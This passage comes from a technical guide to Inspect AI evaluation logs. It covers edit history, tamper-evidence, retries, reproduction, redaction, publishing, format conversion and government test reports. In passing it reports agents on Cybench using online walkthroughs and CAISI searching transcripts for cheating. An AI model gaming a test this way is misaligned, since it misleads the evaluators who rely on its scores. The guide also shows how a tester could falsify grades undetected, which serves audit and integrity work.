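The original tags remain in `log.eval.tags`, and Inspect appends each edit to a list called `log_updates`. The tag has no fixed meaning. One laboratory might add "qa_passed" after reading every transcript and another after checking that the file opens, so readers need the note to know what was checked. Inspect ignores edits that change nothing. If a second reviewer adds "qa_passed" to a log that already has it, Inspect records no entry for their review, so each reviewer needs their own tag or metadata field.

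Edits can also have side effects. Until version 0.3.284, editing the tags of a `.json` log could turn decimal numbers in its header into text. A temperature of 0.5 would become the string "0.5", which some analysis programs would not recognise as a number.

### How far the history is an audit trail

The history is useful among colleagues who edit logs honestly, but it proves little to an outsider. Inspect accepts any text as the author's name, and the reason is optional. More importantly, only Inspect's editing functions write the history, and nobody has to use them. These lines change the same grade without adding an entry:

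```python
sample = next(s for s in log.samples
              if s.id == "password-storage" and s.epoch == 2)
sample.scores["model_graded_fact"].value = "C"
recompute_metrics(log)
write_eval_log(log)
```

A forger who left Gemini's original verdict in the transcript would create contradictions in the log. If they changed the verdict too, the log would look untouched.

Inspect has no built-in defence against this. The UK AI Security Institute's reference for the log functions lists none that sign a log, compute a checksum for it or verify it later. The closest feature is support for ETags, the version labels that Amazon S3 gives to stored files. Inspect can refuse to save a log if its ETag has changed since somebody read it. This stops two people from accidentally overwriting each other's work, but someone who wants to falsify a log can read the latest version first. An `.eval` file also contains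 the checksums found in any zip archive. These reveal accidental damage but not deliberate edits, because a program that rewrites the archive computes new ones.

Inspect is not unusual in this. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) proposes a common way to test agents. It acknowledges that its reports are unsigned files that any party could edit, and plans to add hashes and signatures. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) argues that no major conference in the field has a way to tie a paper's numbers to a real run.

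An organisation that needs stronger evidence has to add it around Inspect:

| Control | What it adds | What a dishonest tester could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | Nobody can replace the stored file for a fixed period | Alter the log before storing it |
| A hash published elsewhere | Readers can detect any later change to the file | Publish the hash of an altered log |
| A digital signature | Readers know who vouches for the file | Sign a false log |
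| A timestamp from an outside authority | The file existed by a certain date | Run the test ten times and timestamp only the best |
| An append-only register of runs | Readers can detect deleted or altered entries | Leave a run out of the register |

Most of the necessary tools already exist. OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, has a format for signing AI models that lists the hash of every file and keeps the signature separate. Signing leaves the files unchanged, so the same approach should work for a folder of logs. Google (2025) announced plans to work with industry partners on tamper-proof records for machine learning, including evaluation results. For records of agent runs, *NovaFabric* (2026) combines a signature, an outside timestamp and a register. The register is a Merkle log, which computes one combined hash from the hashes of all entries, so anyone who saved an earlier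 combined hash can detect whether those entries were changed afterwards.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) explains that a signature ties an author to a claim, and people who discover that the claim was false can trust that author less in future. Signing a log is therefore useful even though it doesn't make the log true, because a laboratory that signs its logs can't later blame an embarrassing one on somebody else.

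Proving that a run took place is harder. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes running the model inside a protected part of a processor, which signs a record of the model, the prompt and the output. That suits an agency with its own hardware. A tester who calls GPT-6 Luna over the internet can't do it alone, because the model runs on OpenAI's computers. The best independent evidence in such a log is probably OpenAI's request identifiers, if the company is willing to confirm them.

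Testers can also commit to a claim in advance. Before the run, *PRML pre-registration integration for Inspect AI eval logs*, a third-party add-on, hashes the claim, such as "at least 95 per cent refusals on 500 samples", together with the dataset's hash and the model version. Afterwards it checks the log against the claim and reports whether anyone has altered the fields. This makes it harder to lower the threshold after seeing the result, but only if the tester gave the first hash to someone else.

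The simplest protection is to treat a finished log as permanent and save each correction as a new file. Batzner and colleagues propose this for their own collection of results, in which a corrected record points to the one it replaces and a retracted record stays in place with a label. In the security test, the tester would keep `security_advice.eval` in write-once storage and publish it alongside the corrected copy. Anyone could then compare the two files and find every difference, including any not recorded in the history.

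### Retries and crash recovery

Repeating part of a run also affects the record, and some kinds of retry leave much less evidence than others:

| Action | What Inspect writes | What may be missing afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `inspect eval-retry` | A new log with the same task identifier | Nothing; the old log remains |
| Retries in an eval set | A new log | The failed logs, which Inspect deletes by default |
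| `--retry-on-error` | The earlier errors, in the sample's `error_retries` | Most of the failed attempt's transcript |
| `inspect log recover` | A new file ending in `-recovered.eval` | The crashed file, if the tester chose `--overwrite` |

One run of the security test lost power after 137 of its 200 attempts. According to UK AISI's *Handling Errors*, `inspect eval-retry` first tries to recover finished samples from the temporary database, which Inspect keeps for three days, then reuses them and runs the rest. The new log would therefore contain 137 attempts from before the crash and 63 from after it.

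The attempts before and after the crash may not have had the same test, because a retry runs the current version of the task file named in the log. If the tester rewrote `expert.txt` after the crash, 63 attempts would have new instructions and the overall accuracy would combine results from both versions. A reader can use the samples' start times to find where the retry began, then compare the system messages before and after that point.

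When running an eval set, Inspect by default deletes failed logs after a successful retry, and since version 0.3.277 it also removes older logs from interrupted attempts. The remaining logs therefore don't show how often a test crashed. The option `--no-retry-cleanup`, listed in UK AISI's *inspect eval-set*, keeps the failed logs, and testers who use logs as documentation should turn it on.

Retrying individual samples can change the score. Suppose an agent solves a task in 40 per cent of attempts, answers wrongly in 30 per cent and crashes because of its own bug in 30 per cent. If a crash counts as a failure, its success rate is 0.40. With one retry after each crash, the rate rises to 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.52, although the agent is no better. UK AISI warns about this and advises testers to compare the results of retried samples with those of the others. Retries are harmless when the cause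 is a busy server, which has nothing to do with the agent's ability. A reviewer can usually tell the two cases apart from the stored error message, but can't see what led up to the error, because Inspect keeps the failed attempt's events only from the last model call onwards.

Recovered logs also need checking, because until 25 October 2026 a recovered sample could lose part of its input, target or scores. If testers close a crashed run by marking its unfinished samples as stopped by the operator, they also make every earlier error in the log final. With the option `--incomplete-max 0.1`, Inspect will not close the run this way if more than a tenth of the expected samples were still running. That many would suggest a general failure, such as an outage at the provider, rather than a few stuck agents.

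### Repeating a run from its log

A tester can extract the configuration from a log and use it to start another run:

```bash
inspect log export-config logs/security_advice.eval > run.yaml
inspect eval --run-config run.yaml
```

The exported file contains the task, the model, the grader and other model roles, the generation settings, the solver and the limits. Using the file is much safer than copying settings from a paper by hand, though it has had faults. Before version 0.3.277, Inspect rejected an exported setting that specified which tokens count towards the token limit, so a run that counted only output tokens could not be repeated from the file.

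Settings may also have changed during the original run. The function `effective_eval_config` applies those changes to the starting configuration and returns the settings in force at the end. If someone doubled the token limit after 80 of the 200 attempts, a repeat that used either limit throughout would not match the original run.

Even a perfect configuration file repeats only the settings. To reproduce the result, a tester also needs four things that the file merely refers to:

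- **The code.** The tester has to check out the commit in the log and install the same version of Inspect and of the other packages that the task uses.
- **The data.** A dataset on Hugging Face or a company's server may have changed since the first run.
- **The model.** A provider can update a hosted model without changing its name. With open weights, the serving program and its version also matter, and *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference Backend* (2026) complains that major papers often report the program vaguely or not at all.
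- **The sandbox.** This is the isolated machine in which an agent works. Testers usually build it from a container image, a package of software whose name can later refer to different contents. A hash of the image fixes the contents. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) covers eight papers on agent tests, and none of them fully disclosed an image identified in this way.

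Published results rarely allow even the first step. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) finds that 4,975 of 5,079 results on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, lack at least one of the minimum fields needed to reproduce them.

The score can change between runs even when everything is held constant. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 complete runs of one configuration of LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 tasks for agents that use tools. The scores ranged from 57.9 to 76.8 per cent, with a mean of 69.4 and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. The difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 7.6 points (5.4 × √2), so a gap of that size is weak evidence of which of two models is better. Part of the variation came from the agent and part from the grader, which wrote new criteria for each task every time. A tester can reduce the grader's part by fixing the criteria in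 advance.

A reproduction therefore succeeds if its score falls within the range that chance would produce. A tester who gets 0.53 on the security test after an original 0.50 has no reason to suspect a fault. Identical answers would be a much stricter requirement, and they are unlikely at a temperature of 0.5.

### What happened when people tried

The maintainers of Inspect Evals have routinely had to reproduce published results because they rebuild other people's tests in Inspect. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes eight months of this work, by the end of which the collection had more than 70 evaluations. Contributors run a leading model on the new version and compare its score with the original. A deviation of more than 5 per cent requires an investigation. These investigations are "fairly common" because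 the original authors often leave out settings such as the temperature or the exact endpoint.

Money limits how strict this check can be. Contributors run the whole dataset if they can, but they often settle for a random subset that costs at most $100 or covers 10 to 20 per cent of the questions. If a model's accuracy on 1,000 questions is 70 per cent, its accuracy on a random 100 of them will differ by more than five percentage points about a quarter of the time, even if the new version has no faults. A fault that changes accuracy by five points could easily go unnoticed. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge the noise and the risk of missing rare cases. When an agent completes no tasks, which makes scores useless for comparison, they require someone to read the logs for obvious problems such as a broken tool.

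They also have a method for deciding how many epochs a test needs. Contributors first run 100 samples for ten epochs, then look for a number of epochs, *K*, at which the average variance between attempts at the same question, divided by *K*, is much smaller than the variance between questions. In the security test, results vary between attempts only on the ten questions that the model gets right half the time. Each has a variance of 0.25, so the average over all 50 questions is 0.05, and dividing by four epochs gives 0.0125. The variance between questions is about 0.20, which is about 16 times as large. A fifth epoch would hardly improve the estimate, and the money would be better spent on new questions.

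Batzner and colleagues had more data for their comparison with HELM, since Stanford has released the individual answers. They reran fourteen benchmarks on Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B, for a total of 42 comparisons. They matched questions by a hash of each prompt and its first correct answer instead of by identifier, which turned out to be essential.

On the Entity-Matching benchmark, which asks whether two product listings describe the same item, both sides had 1,000 questions with the same identifiers, but the two sets had no questions in common. HELM picks the questions from a table at random with a fixed seed, and a newer version of pandas, a common data-processing package, had put the rows in a different order. Anyone who matched the results by identifier would have compared answers to unrelated questions. The researchers confirmed the cause by installing the old version of pandas,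 which reproduced the official set of questions.

The other 39 comparisons could be matched up, but they showed several kinds of disagreement. The blank Pythia answers on the reasoning test, for instance, had originally contained text. That text began with a line break, which HELM's settings treated as the signal to stop, so everything after it was removed before scoring. The official run had apparently gone through the hosting company Together AI, while the rerun used Hugging Face's software on a local machine. Both requested a temperature of 0, which should have removed most of the randomness. The researchers could see the blanks in the converted results, but they needed HELM's lower-level files to find the cause.

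On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92 per cent of the scores agreed for each model. The temperature was 1, so answers could vary between runs, which explains the disagreement. If a model has a probability *p* of being marked right on a question in any one run, two runs agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². With *p* = 0.04 this is 0.923, so agreement of 92 per cent could come from a model that is nearly always wrong in both runs. The official files also kept one answer per question while the rerun kept five, so the two sets of scores weren't fully comparable.

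Some smaller differences remained unexplained, mostly for Pythia. The questions matched and the answers themselves had changed, but the records did not contain enough information to tell whether the cause was the model's weights, their numerical precision, the conversion of text into tokens or the serving software. An Inspect log with full recording of raw calls would probably have revealed the missing Pythia text sooner, but it would not have settled these cases if the provider had not disclosed the precision and software. The study also covered only small, older models answering one prompt at a time. Agent runs add tools, a sandbox and many more model calls, each of which can make the second run differ from the first.

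## Publishing logs and converting them to shared formats

The tester of the security test could publish only the result, "50 per cent", or release the whole log. Because Inspect can read a log in parts, several steps in between are possible:

| Release | Contents | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Score alone | One number | Whether it looks plausible beside other published scores |
| Header | Model, grader, settings, limits, sample counts and metrics | Whether two runs had the same settings, and whether samples are missing |
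| Sample summaries | Question, target, any error and the scores of each attempt | The arithmetic behind the score, and the answer key |
| Selected transcripts | Messages, tool calls and grading for some attempts | Whether those attempts got the right grades |
| Full log | Everything Inspect recorded | Every grade, and how often the model refused, cheated or ran out of time |

With the header, a reader learns that the standard error is 0.064 and can work out a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.37 to 0.63. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes that almost all evaluations report such an interval. (ISED is Canada's innovation department, and the post belongs to a series by an international network of government AI testers.)

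The header can also contain more than a tester means to share. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the header of an `.eval` log includes the combined score for each question, which the header of a `.json` log omits. Readers can use these 50 scores to recompute the accuracy. If all four attempts at a question gave the same answer, the combined record can also contain that answer and the grader's explanation. A tester who wants to share only settings would need to remove these records first.

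Sample summaries are an awkward middle option because they reveal every question and target, which many testers most want to protect, but omit the model's answers, which readers need to judge the grading. For a private test, it may be better to release the score for each attempt under neutral identifiers, without the questions.

Selected transcripts can give a misleading picture of a test. A laboratory could show three impressive attempts and leave out the forty in which the agent gave up. One remedy is for the laboratory to publish a hash of the full log before an outsider picks the samples at random. Anyone who later gets the full log can confirm that it matches the hash.

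How much of a transcript readers need depends on their question. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the agent's actions may be enough for someone looking for signs of skill in failed attempts, while someone checking for cheating also needs the full instructions. They also want logs to include the grader's input, criteria and decision.

### Putting a log online

This command copies a folder of logs, together with the log viewer, into a new folder that an ordinary web server can host:

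```bash
inspect view bundle --log-dir public-logs --output-dir logs-www
```

UK AISI suggests GitHub Pages, Amazon S3 or Netlify as hosts for published logs. Readers need only a browser, and a web address can point to a particular log. With Inspect Viz, a charting package from Meridian Labs, a point on a chart can link to a single message, so a reader who doubts a result can open the evidence from the chart.

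The command publishes every log in the folder, so testers should first copy the files they have chosen to a separate folder. Otherwise, the logs of their pilot runs will go online too. Visitors can also download the complete log files, because the viewer fetches parts of them from the server and a visitor can request the whole files the same way.

The bundle contains a `robots.txt` file with instructions for web crawlers not to index the site. Crawlers look for this file only at the root of a website, so a tester who puts the bundle in a subfolder has to add the instructions to the `robots.txt` file at the root. Crawlers can also ignore the instructions, so the file is weak protection against test questions ending up in a model's training data.

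Hugging Face offers two kinds of hosting. If the output path starts with `hf/`, Inspect publishes the viewer as a web page called a Space. A storage bucket holds the log files themselves and can be private, which suits a group of reviewers with accounts. Testers can also share logs from their own computer. By default, `inspect view` is available only on that machine, but UK AISI's *inspect view* describes a `--host` option that opens it to others. The command has no password option, so the tester has to control access some other way.

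Programs written in other languages can get any log as plain JSON from `inspect log dump`, and `inspect log schema` prints a formal description of the fields.

Publishing also creates a risk for readers, who open files that strangers wrote. Since version 0.3.282 (19 October 2026), the viewer has enforced a content security policy, a set of browser rules that limit what a page can load and run. On 31 October, the UK AI Security Institute also changed `inspect score` so that the command no longer imports a file just because a log names it as the scorer. A bundle includes its own copy of the viewer, so publishers probably have to rebuild old bundles to get viewer fixes.

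### Why testers withhold logs

**Contamination** occurs when test questions enter a model's training data. The model may then remember the answers, and its score no longer shows how well it would do on new questions. Deleting the targets from a log does not prevent this, because any answer marked "correct" still reveals the target. A successful agent transcript reveals even more, because it is a complete walkthrough of the task. CAISI found that agents on Cybench had already used walkthroughs from the internet.

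Some test authors add canary strings, unusual text that helps detect whether a model has trained on the test. ISED doubts that anyone can reliably keep public material out of training sets, and recommends holding back a large part of each test. Otherwise, a developer could use the released questions to generate similar ones for training. The hidden part also serves as a control. If a later model does much better on the public questions than on the hidden ones, contamination is a likely cause.

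Such a control needs many questions. Suppose the tester publishes a random 25 of the 50 security questions and a new model scores 0.80 on those and 0.55 on the rest. If scores vary between questions as much as GPT-6 Luna's did, the standard error is about 0.09 for each half and about 0.13 for the difference, so even this gap of 25 percentage points would be only about two standard errors.

**Hazardous content** is harder to release in any form. A test of knowledge about biological weapons may contain dangerous instructions in its targets and in the model's answers. Readers can use the log of a successful jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safety training, to repeat it. For dangerous datasets, ISED suggests publishing a description of how the questions were made and checked, some metadata and, possibly, invented examples.

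Companies may also consider their agents' instructions and tools trade secrets. Logs can contain personal data, such as real customers' messages or the names of reviewers in provenance records.

**Credentials** can enter a log by accident. Suppose an agent prints its environment variables to find out why a program failed, and one of them is a secret key. Inspect records the tool's output, and the key may appear again in the input of every later model call. Testers should revoke any key the agent could access before they publish the log, because they might miss a copy when removing it.

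### What redaction costs the reader

*Redaction* means removing sensitive parts of a log and publishing the rest. This is difficult because the same text appears in many places. A question from the security test is in the sample's `input`, its `messages`, the events for the model's and grader's calls, and the raw requests. Inspect also moves large blocks of text to a separate store of attachments.

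Inspect's editing functions are unsuitable for this job because their purpose is to preserve what was there before. If the tester uses `edit_eval_log` to remove the question writer's name, "j.smith", from the metadata, the original value stays in `log.eval.metadata`. The tester instead has to delete the text directly, save a new file and then search it:

```bash
inspect log dump public-logs/security_advice.eval | grep -cF "j.smith"
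```

The result should be 0. Searching the `.eval` file itself would miss the name because the file is compressed. The command finds only exact matches, so names in images and misspelled names need a separate check.

Each kind of redaction prevents particular checks:

| Removed | What a reader can no longer check |
|---|---|
| Questions and targets | Whether the answer key is right |
| The model's answers | Whether the grader was right, and whether any answers were blank |
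| Instructions to the agent | Whether an action broke the rules |
| Tool results | Whether the agent did the task or found a solution online |
| Secret keys | Usually nothing |

τ-Bench Airline shows how much this can matter. If Sierra had withheld the airline's policy as a trade secret, Kirgis and colleagues could not have found the nine tasks whose expected answers contradicted it.

A tester redacting a log can replace each secret with a label, such as "[customer 1]", and use the same label throughout so that readers can still follow who did what. A note in the log's metadata can list the kinds of text removed. Replacing a short answer with its hash is unsafe because readers can hash every likely answer and look for a match. If the target is a letter from A to D, they only have to try four.

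The alternative is *gated access*, in which only approved readers can see the full log. ISED distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments and independent overseers, and the developers of the tested system, who may need details of a weakness to fix it. One run could therefore have a public header, a redacted log for researchers and a complete log for a government institute. Gated access preserves the evidence, but everyone else has to trust the approved readers, who may not be free to publish what they find.

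### The proposal to release logs by default

Kirgis and colleagues argue that log release, with gated access where appropriate, should be the "default expectation" for major new benchmarks, large leaderboards, and the internal tests that developers cite when they release a model. They write that developers releasing models now ask the public "to trust benchmark results without evidence". They attribute this partly to the cost of log analysis and partly to the lack of consequences for skipping it.

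They expect objections about contamination, trade secrets and privacy, and propose anonymisation and gated access in response. This works well for many tests of coding or customer service, where a tester can remove the few sensitive details and leave most of the evidence. It works less well for a private test whose questions must stay secret, because redaction removes most of what a reader needs.

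The proposal also leaves open who would control access to the logs. A developer that chose its own readers could exclude its critics and still claim to have released its logs. An independent body would be more credible. ISED already suggests that impartial third parties keep the hidden parts of test datasets, and they could hold logs in the same way.

ISED also favours transparency by default, but it requires fewer details. Its minimum list covers the purpose of the test, the method, the model's settings, the limitations and any conflicts of interest. A tester could meet all five requirements with a written report and no transcripts. That is more practical for small teams, but readers would have to trust the grading.

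### Every Eval Ever

Even a published log can be hard to compare with results from other programs. Every Eval Ever addresses this with a shared *schema*, a set of named fields with rules for their contents, and a public database of results. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from many institutions, launched the project in February 2026. Batzner and colleagues developed the schema with structured feedback from about 40 researchers and less structured feedback from about 110 more. They included a field if someone already reported it, others could be expected to report it in future, and most contributors thought it necessary for interpreting or reusing a score.

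Each record covers one run of one model. A main file holds the source, the model, the settings and the results, and an optional second file holds the individual samples. This is a shortened record for the security test:

```json
{
  "source_metadata": {
    "source_type": "evaluation_run",
    "source_organization_name": "Example Lab",
    "evaluator_relationship": "third_party"
  },
  "eval_library": {"name": "inspect_ai", "version": "0.3.287"},
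  "model_info": {
    "id": "openai/gpt-6-luna", "inference_platform": "openai"
  },
  "evaluation_results": [{
    "evaluation_name": "security_advice",
    "metric_config": {"lower_is_better": false},
    "score_details": {"score": 0.5},
    "generation_config": {
      "generation_args": {"temperature": 0.5, "max_tokens": 1000}
    }
  }]
}
```

The first block records who ran the test and whether they also developed the model. Inspect has no named field for this information. The field `lower_is_better` helps anyone who combines results from many tests, because 0.31 could be a poor score for coding but a good one for toxicity.

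### An Inspect log in the converter

Batzner and colleagues provide converters for Inspect, HELM and lm-evaluation-harness. The Inspect converter accepts both `.eval` and `.json` files and treats the main fields like this:

| Inspect log | Every Eval Ever | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| `stats.started_at` | `evaluation_timestamp` | Kept |
| `eval.packages` | `eval_library` | Inspect's version kept |
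| `eval.model` | `model_info` | Name standardised and platform listed separately |
| `eval.dataset` | `source_data` | Details of a local file moved to a general field |
| Accuracy | `score_details.score` | Kept |
| Standard error | `score_details.uncertainty` | Attached to the score instead of listed as its own metric |
| Temperature, limits, tools and sandbox | `generation_config` | Gathered in one place |
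| `plan` | `generation_config` | Stored there as text |
| `samples` | Second file | One line per attempt, with less detail |

Some of these changes improve the record. The converter can turn `openai/azure/gpt-4o-mini`, for example, into `openai/gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18`, because the model's responses contained the dated name.

The published mapping suggests that converting the security test's log would lose some important details. The converter records the grader if its name and instructions are among the scorer's parameters. The security test names Gemini as a model role instead, and the mapping doesn't mention roles, so a reader of the converted record might not learn which model graded the answers.

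The instructions to the model could also be lost. For a test with one question and one answer, the converter builds the input from the user's messages, but the text of `expert.txt` is in a system message. The stored plan would probably contain only the file's name. Agent tests should lose less because the converter keeps the whole sequence of messages, including tool calls.

Results from **repeated attempts** may also change. For each sample's score, the converter first checks for the question's combined score. If GPT-6 Luna got the password question right twice in four attempts, the lines for all four attempts could show 0.5. A reader could work out that two attempts succeeded but would have to read the answers to find out which two.

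**Unscored samples** are the most serious problem. If a sample has no score, the converter compares the model's answer with the target. Correct answers in the security test rarely repeat the target word for word, so this comparison would probably mark them wrong. If Gemini's grades were unreadable for five questions, as in the earlier example, the converter would copy Inspect's accuracy of 0.556 to the main file, but averaging the converted samples could give 0.50.

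The mapping also has no stated place for the git commit, the edit history or the full list of events. Contributors can put extra information in general-purpose fields, where a link to the original log and the log's hash would be sensible additions.

A short record can lose important context. For example, a copy of the data on Hugging Face includes eleven converted Inspect runs that Arcadia Impact made on GAIA, a test for AI assistants. The table preserves the Inspect versions and most of the exact model names, though one entry is only `mistral-small-latest`. Every score in the table is a multiple of 1/26, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score of 0.1154, which is 3/26. GAIA's public question set has 165 questions, 26 of them at the hardest level, so the runs probably covered only that level, but the table calls the test simply "GAIA".

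EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* describes a second converter, which shortens results further for a model's page. It passes on the dataset, task, score and date, with a link to the complete record. As described, it supports four benchmarks. Model developers can hide results on their own pages, but the record in the Every Eval Ever database remains.

### What the collected records contain

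As of 4 May 2026, the database covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, with results from 31 formats. The platform that served the model is missing from 184,929 rows and marked as unknown in another 42,260, together more than 98 per cent of all rows.

This figure says little about Inspect logs. About 71 per cent of the rows come from alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers, and papers often give only a table of scores. Batzner and colleagues also calculate averages that give each of the 31 formats equal weight:

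| Field | Average share of records that include it |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Source of the benchmark | 96% |
| Identifier of the metric | 77% |
| Number of samples | 30% |
| Platform | 27% |
| Maximum answer length | 23% |

On this measure, the platform is recorded about a quarter of the time, which is still poor but much better than the row count suggests. Some gaps may not be omissions, because a model running on the tester's own computer has no outside platform to report, and the schema has a separate field for the software that runs a model locally.

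IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* presents the same gap as a failure by model providers, who "identified" the platform 2 per cent of the time. That seems unfair, because many of the results come from researchers and leaderboards. The figure does show how little a reader can recover about a run when a paper reduces it to a row.

The same article estimates that repeating the collected evaluations would cost up to $370,000. Such estimates are based on 1,000 short questions per evaluation, plus 60 per cent for model graders, for a total of about 44 billion tokens. They exclude agents and repeated runs, which cost far more, so the case for reusing results is probably strongest for the agent tests that most need full transcripts.

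### Converting logs for Docent

Docent, Transluce's transcript-analysis tool, is for searching what agents did, while Every Eval Ever is mainly for comparing results, so Docent needs different information from an Inspect log. Transluce provides functions that turn each Inspect sample into an "agent run", so the security test would become 200 agent runs.

| | Every Eval Ever | Docent |
|---|---|---|
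| Main unit | A run of one model | One attempt |
| Messages | Complete for agents, partial for single answers | Converted for every attempt |
| Scores | Standardised | Standardised, with the original score data alongside |
| Information from the header | Spread over named fields | Added to each attempt's metadata |

Keeping the original score data helps a reviewer, since the data should include the grader's explanation. Transluce calls the conversion "low-friction" because the two programs store messages in similar ways.

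Docent combines information from the log's header with the sample's metadata, and keeps the sample's value if both use the same name. If a question about home routers had the metadata `model: "router X200"`, that value could replace the name of the tested AI model. Testers can avoid this by choosing more specific names, such as `router_model`.

Transluce's functions read only `.eval` files, so testers must first convert `.json` logs with `inspect log convert`. Some functions also upload the converted logs. A tester with sensitive logs should use the functions that only convert, then redact the output before sending it anywhere.

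### Inspect logs as one source among many

Batzner and colleagues wrote converters themselves for three harnesses, Inspect, HELM and lm-evaluation-harness, which suggests that Inspect logs are a common source of results. Contributors have added converters for more than a dozen leaderboards and other collections. The project describes itself as a translation layer above the harnesses, so testers don't need to switch to Inspect to take part.

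Converters may even help the other formats survive by making them easier to keep using. Kirgis and colleagues see some benefit in this variety for now, since the field could otherwise settle too early on a poor format, but they consider it crucial that tools can read each other's logs. Converted records can also be incomplete. HELM, for example, spreads a run over several files, and if one optional file is missing, the converted record may have no overall scores. A converter can't supply a setting that nobody recorded, and none of the conversions described here can rebuild a full Inspect log from the shorter result. Publishers should therefore keep the original log even if most people will read the converted version.

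Other software can also use Inspect's format directly. The R package vitals, from Tidyverse, saves evaluations as JSON and includes a copy of the Inspect log viewer, which displays them without any conversion.

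## Who uses Inspect and what they publish

An organisation that "uses Inspect" may run evaluations in it, keep the logs, publish them, or ask other people for theirs. Evidence that it does one of these things is weak evidence that it does the others. For example, a laboratory that runs the security test in Inspect gets a log automatically, but it could delete the log and publish only the result, "50 per cent".

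The UK AI Security Institute, which created Inspect, gave the fullest public account of who uses it in June 2026, when it released its Engineering Playbook and listed several adopters. The institute has an interest in Inspect being widely used. At the launch in 2024, its chair, Ian Hogarth, hoped the platform would become "a building block" for other institutes, according to the UK government's announcement. The adopters' own documents are better evidence, and in at least one case they differ from the institute's account.

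### The British and American institutes

The UK AI Security Institute writes that Inspect powers "many" of its frontier evaluations, so it may run others some other way. It clearly keeps logs, since it studied 6,390 transcripts from its private hacking tasks.

CAISI, its American counterpart, calls Inspect the framework it "uses to run evaluations". It evidently keeps many of its logs too, because it has searched the transcripts of past evaluations for cheating.

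CAISI's published reports show how much of a log reaches the public. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, on nine benchmarks and concluded that it was about eight months behind the leading American models. By DeepSeek's own figures, it was level with models that were only about two months old. Much of the difference between these estimates comes from the choice of benchmarks, but settings also matter. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix faults in real software, tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores. It thinks the likely causes are differences in the system prompt, the token budget and the scaffolding, which is the software that turns a model into an agent.

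The page that CAISI published on 1 May describes these settings briefly. An Inspect log would give most of them exactly:

| Detail | CAISI's page | Inspect log |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature and maximum answer length | "Developer-recommended" | The numbers, if CAISI set them |
| System prompt | "Developer-recommended" | The full text |
| Agent | Inspect's built-in ReAct agent, which alternates between reasoning and using tools | The agent's instructions, tools and parameters |
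| Token budget | 500,000 or 1 million "weighted" tokens per task, depending on the test | The tokens each attempt used, by type |
| Attempts at each task | Not given | The number of epochs |
| Model graders | Not given | Their names, settings and instructions |
| Software version | Not given | The version of Inspect and the git commit |
| Chips that ran the model | Nvidia H200 and B200 | No named field |
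| How CAISI chose the benchmarks | It committed to the set in advance | No named field |

The last two rows show why a log could not replace the report. If CAISI had run twenty benchmarks and published only the nine that made DeepSeek look worst, each of those nine logs could still be complete and accurate. CAISI's commitment to a fixed set of benchmarks addresses this concern, although readers have to take CAISI's word for it.

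CAISI's page describes the settings for DeepSeek's model as "developer-recommended", which is useful only while readers can find the recommendation. DeepSeek could change it, and readers who look it up would then find the wrong settings. The phrase doesn't cover the American models in the same table, for which the page gives the reasoning level but no temperature.

One of the scores is not a direct measurement. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 hacking challenges, CAISI gives DeepSeek V4 Pro 32 per cent but notes that it estimated this from a subset of the challenges. The estimate uses item response theory, a method from school testing. Each model has a capability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and the chance that the model solves the task is

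1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

If a model's capability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of solving the task is one half. CAISI can learn a task's difficulty from other models' results and estimate how DeepSeek V4 Pro would have done on the challenges it never attempted. This is a reasonable method, but the estimate's reliability depends on how many challenges the model did attempt. The page doesn't give that number, whereas the log would list the attempted challenges by name.

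### What readers can work out from later reports

CAISI disclosed more two months later in its 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers another Chinese model. The report gives the numerical precision at which CAISI ran the model and includes a custom prompt for the mathematics tests, without which scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower. It also identifies two tests that ran in Inspect: FrontierScience, a set of hard science questions, and CAISI's own Inspect version of ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks.

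This report also gives standard errors, and they reveal something about the earlier DeepSeek result. CAISI's version of SWE-bench Verified has 489 tasks, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 73.6 per cent. If the model simply passed or failed each task, the standard error would be:

√(0.736 × 0.264 / 489) ≈ 0.020

That is about 2.0 percentage points, but CAISI reports 2.8. The errors for the other four models in the same row all fit 489 tasks. An error of 2.8 points would fit about 250 tasks, so DeepSeek V4 Pro may have attempted only about half of the test, or CAISI may have calculated its error differently. The report doesn't explain the difference, but a log's header would show the number of tasks as `total_samples`.

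On 23 July 2026, the British and American institutes jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It gives GLM-5.2 24 per cent on ExploitBench. CAISI's report from 8 July gives the same model 21.4 per cent on the same benchmark, with a standard error of 0.9. The institutes may have changed the token budget, run more attempts or calculated the score another way, but they don't explain the difference. The difference is too small to change their conclusion that Kimi K3, at 32 per cent, is stronger than GLM-5.2, but it would matter more in a comparison between two models only three points apart.

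The joint assessment doesn't mention Inspect, but the two institutes probably ran the test in it, since both use the framework and CAISI had an Inspect version of ExploitBench by then. A search of government reports for the word "Inspect" would miss this one.

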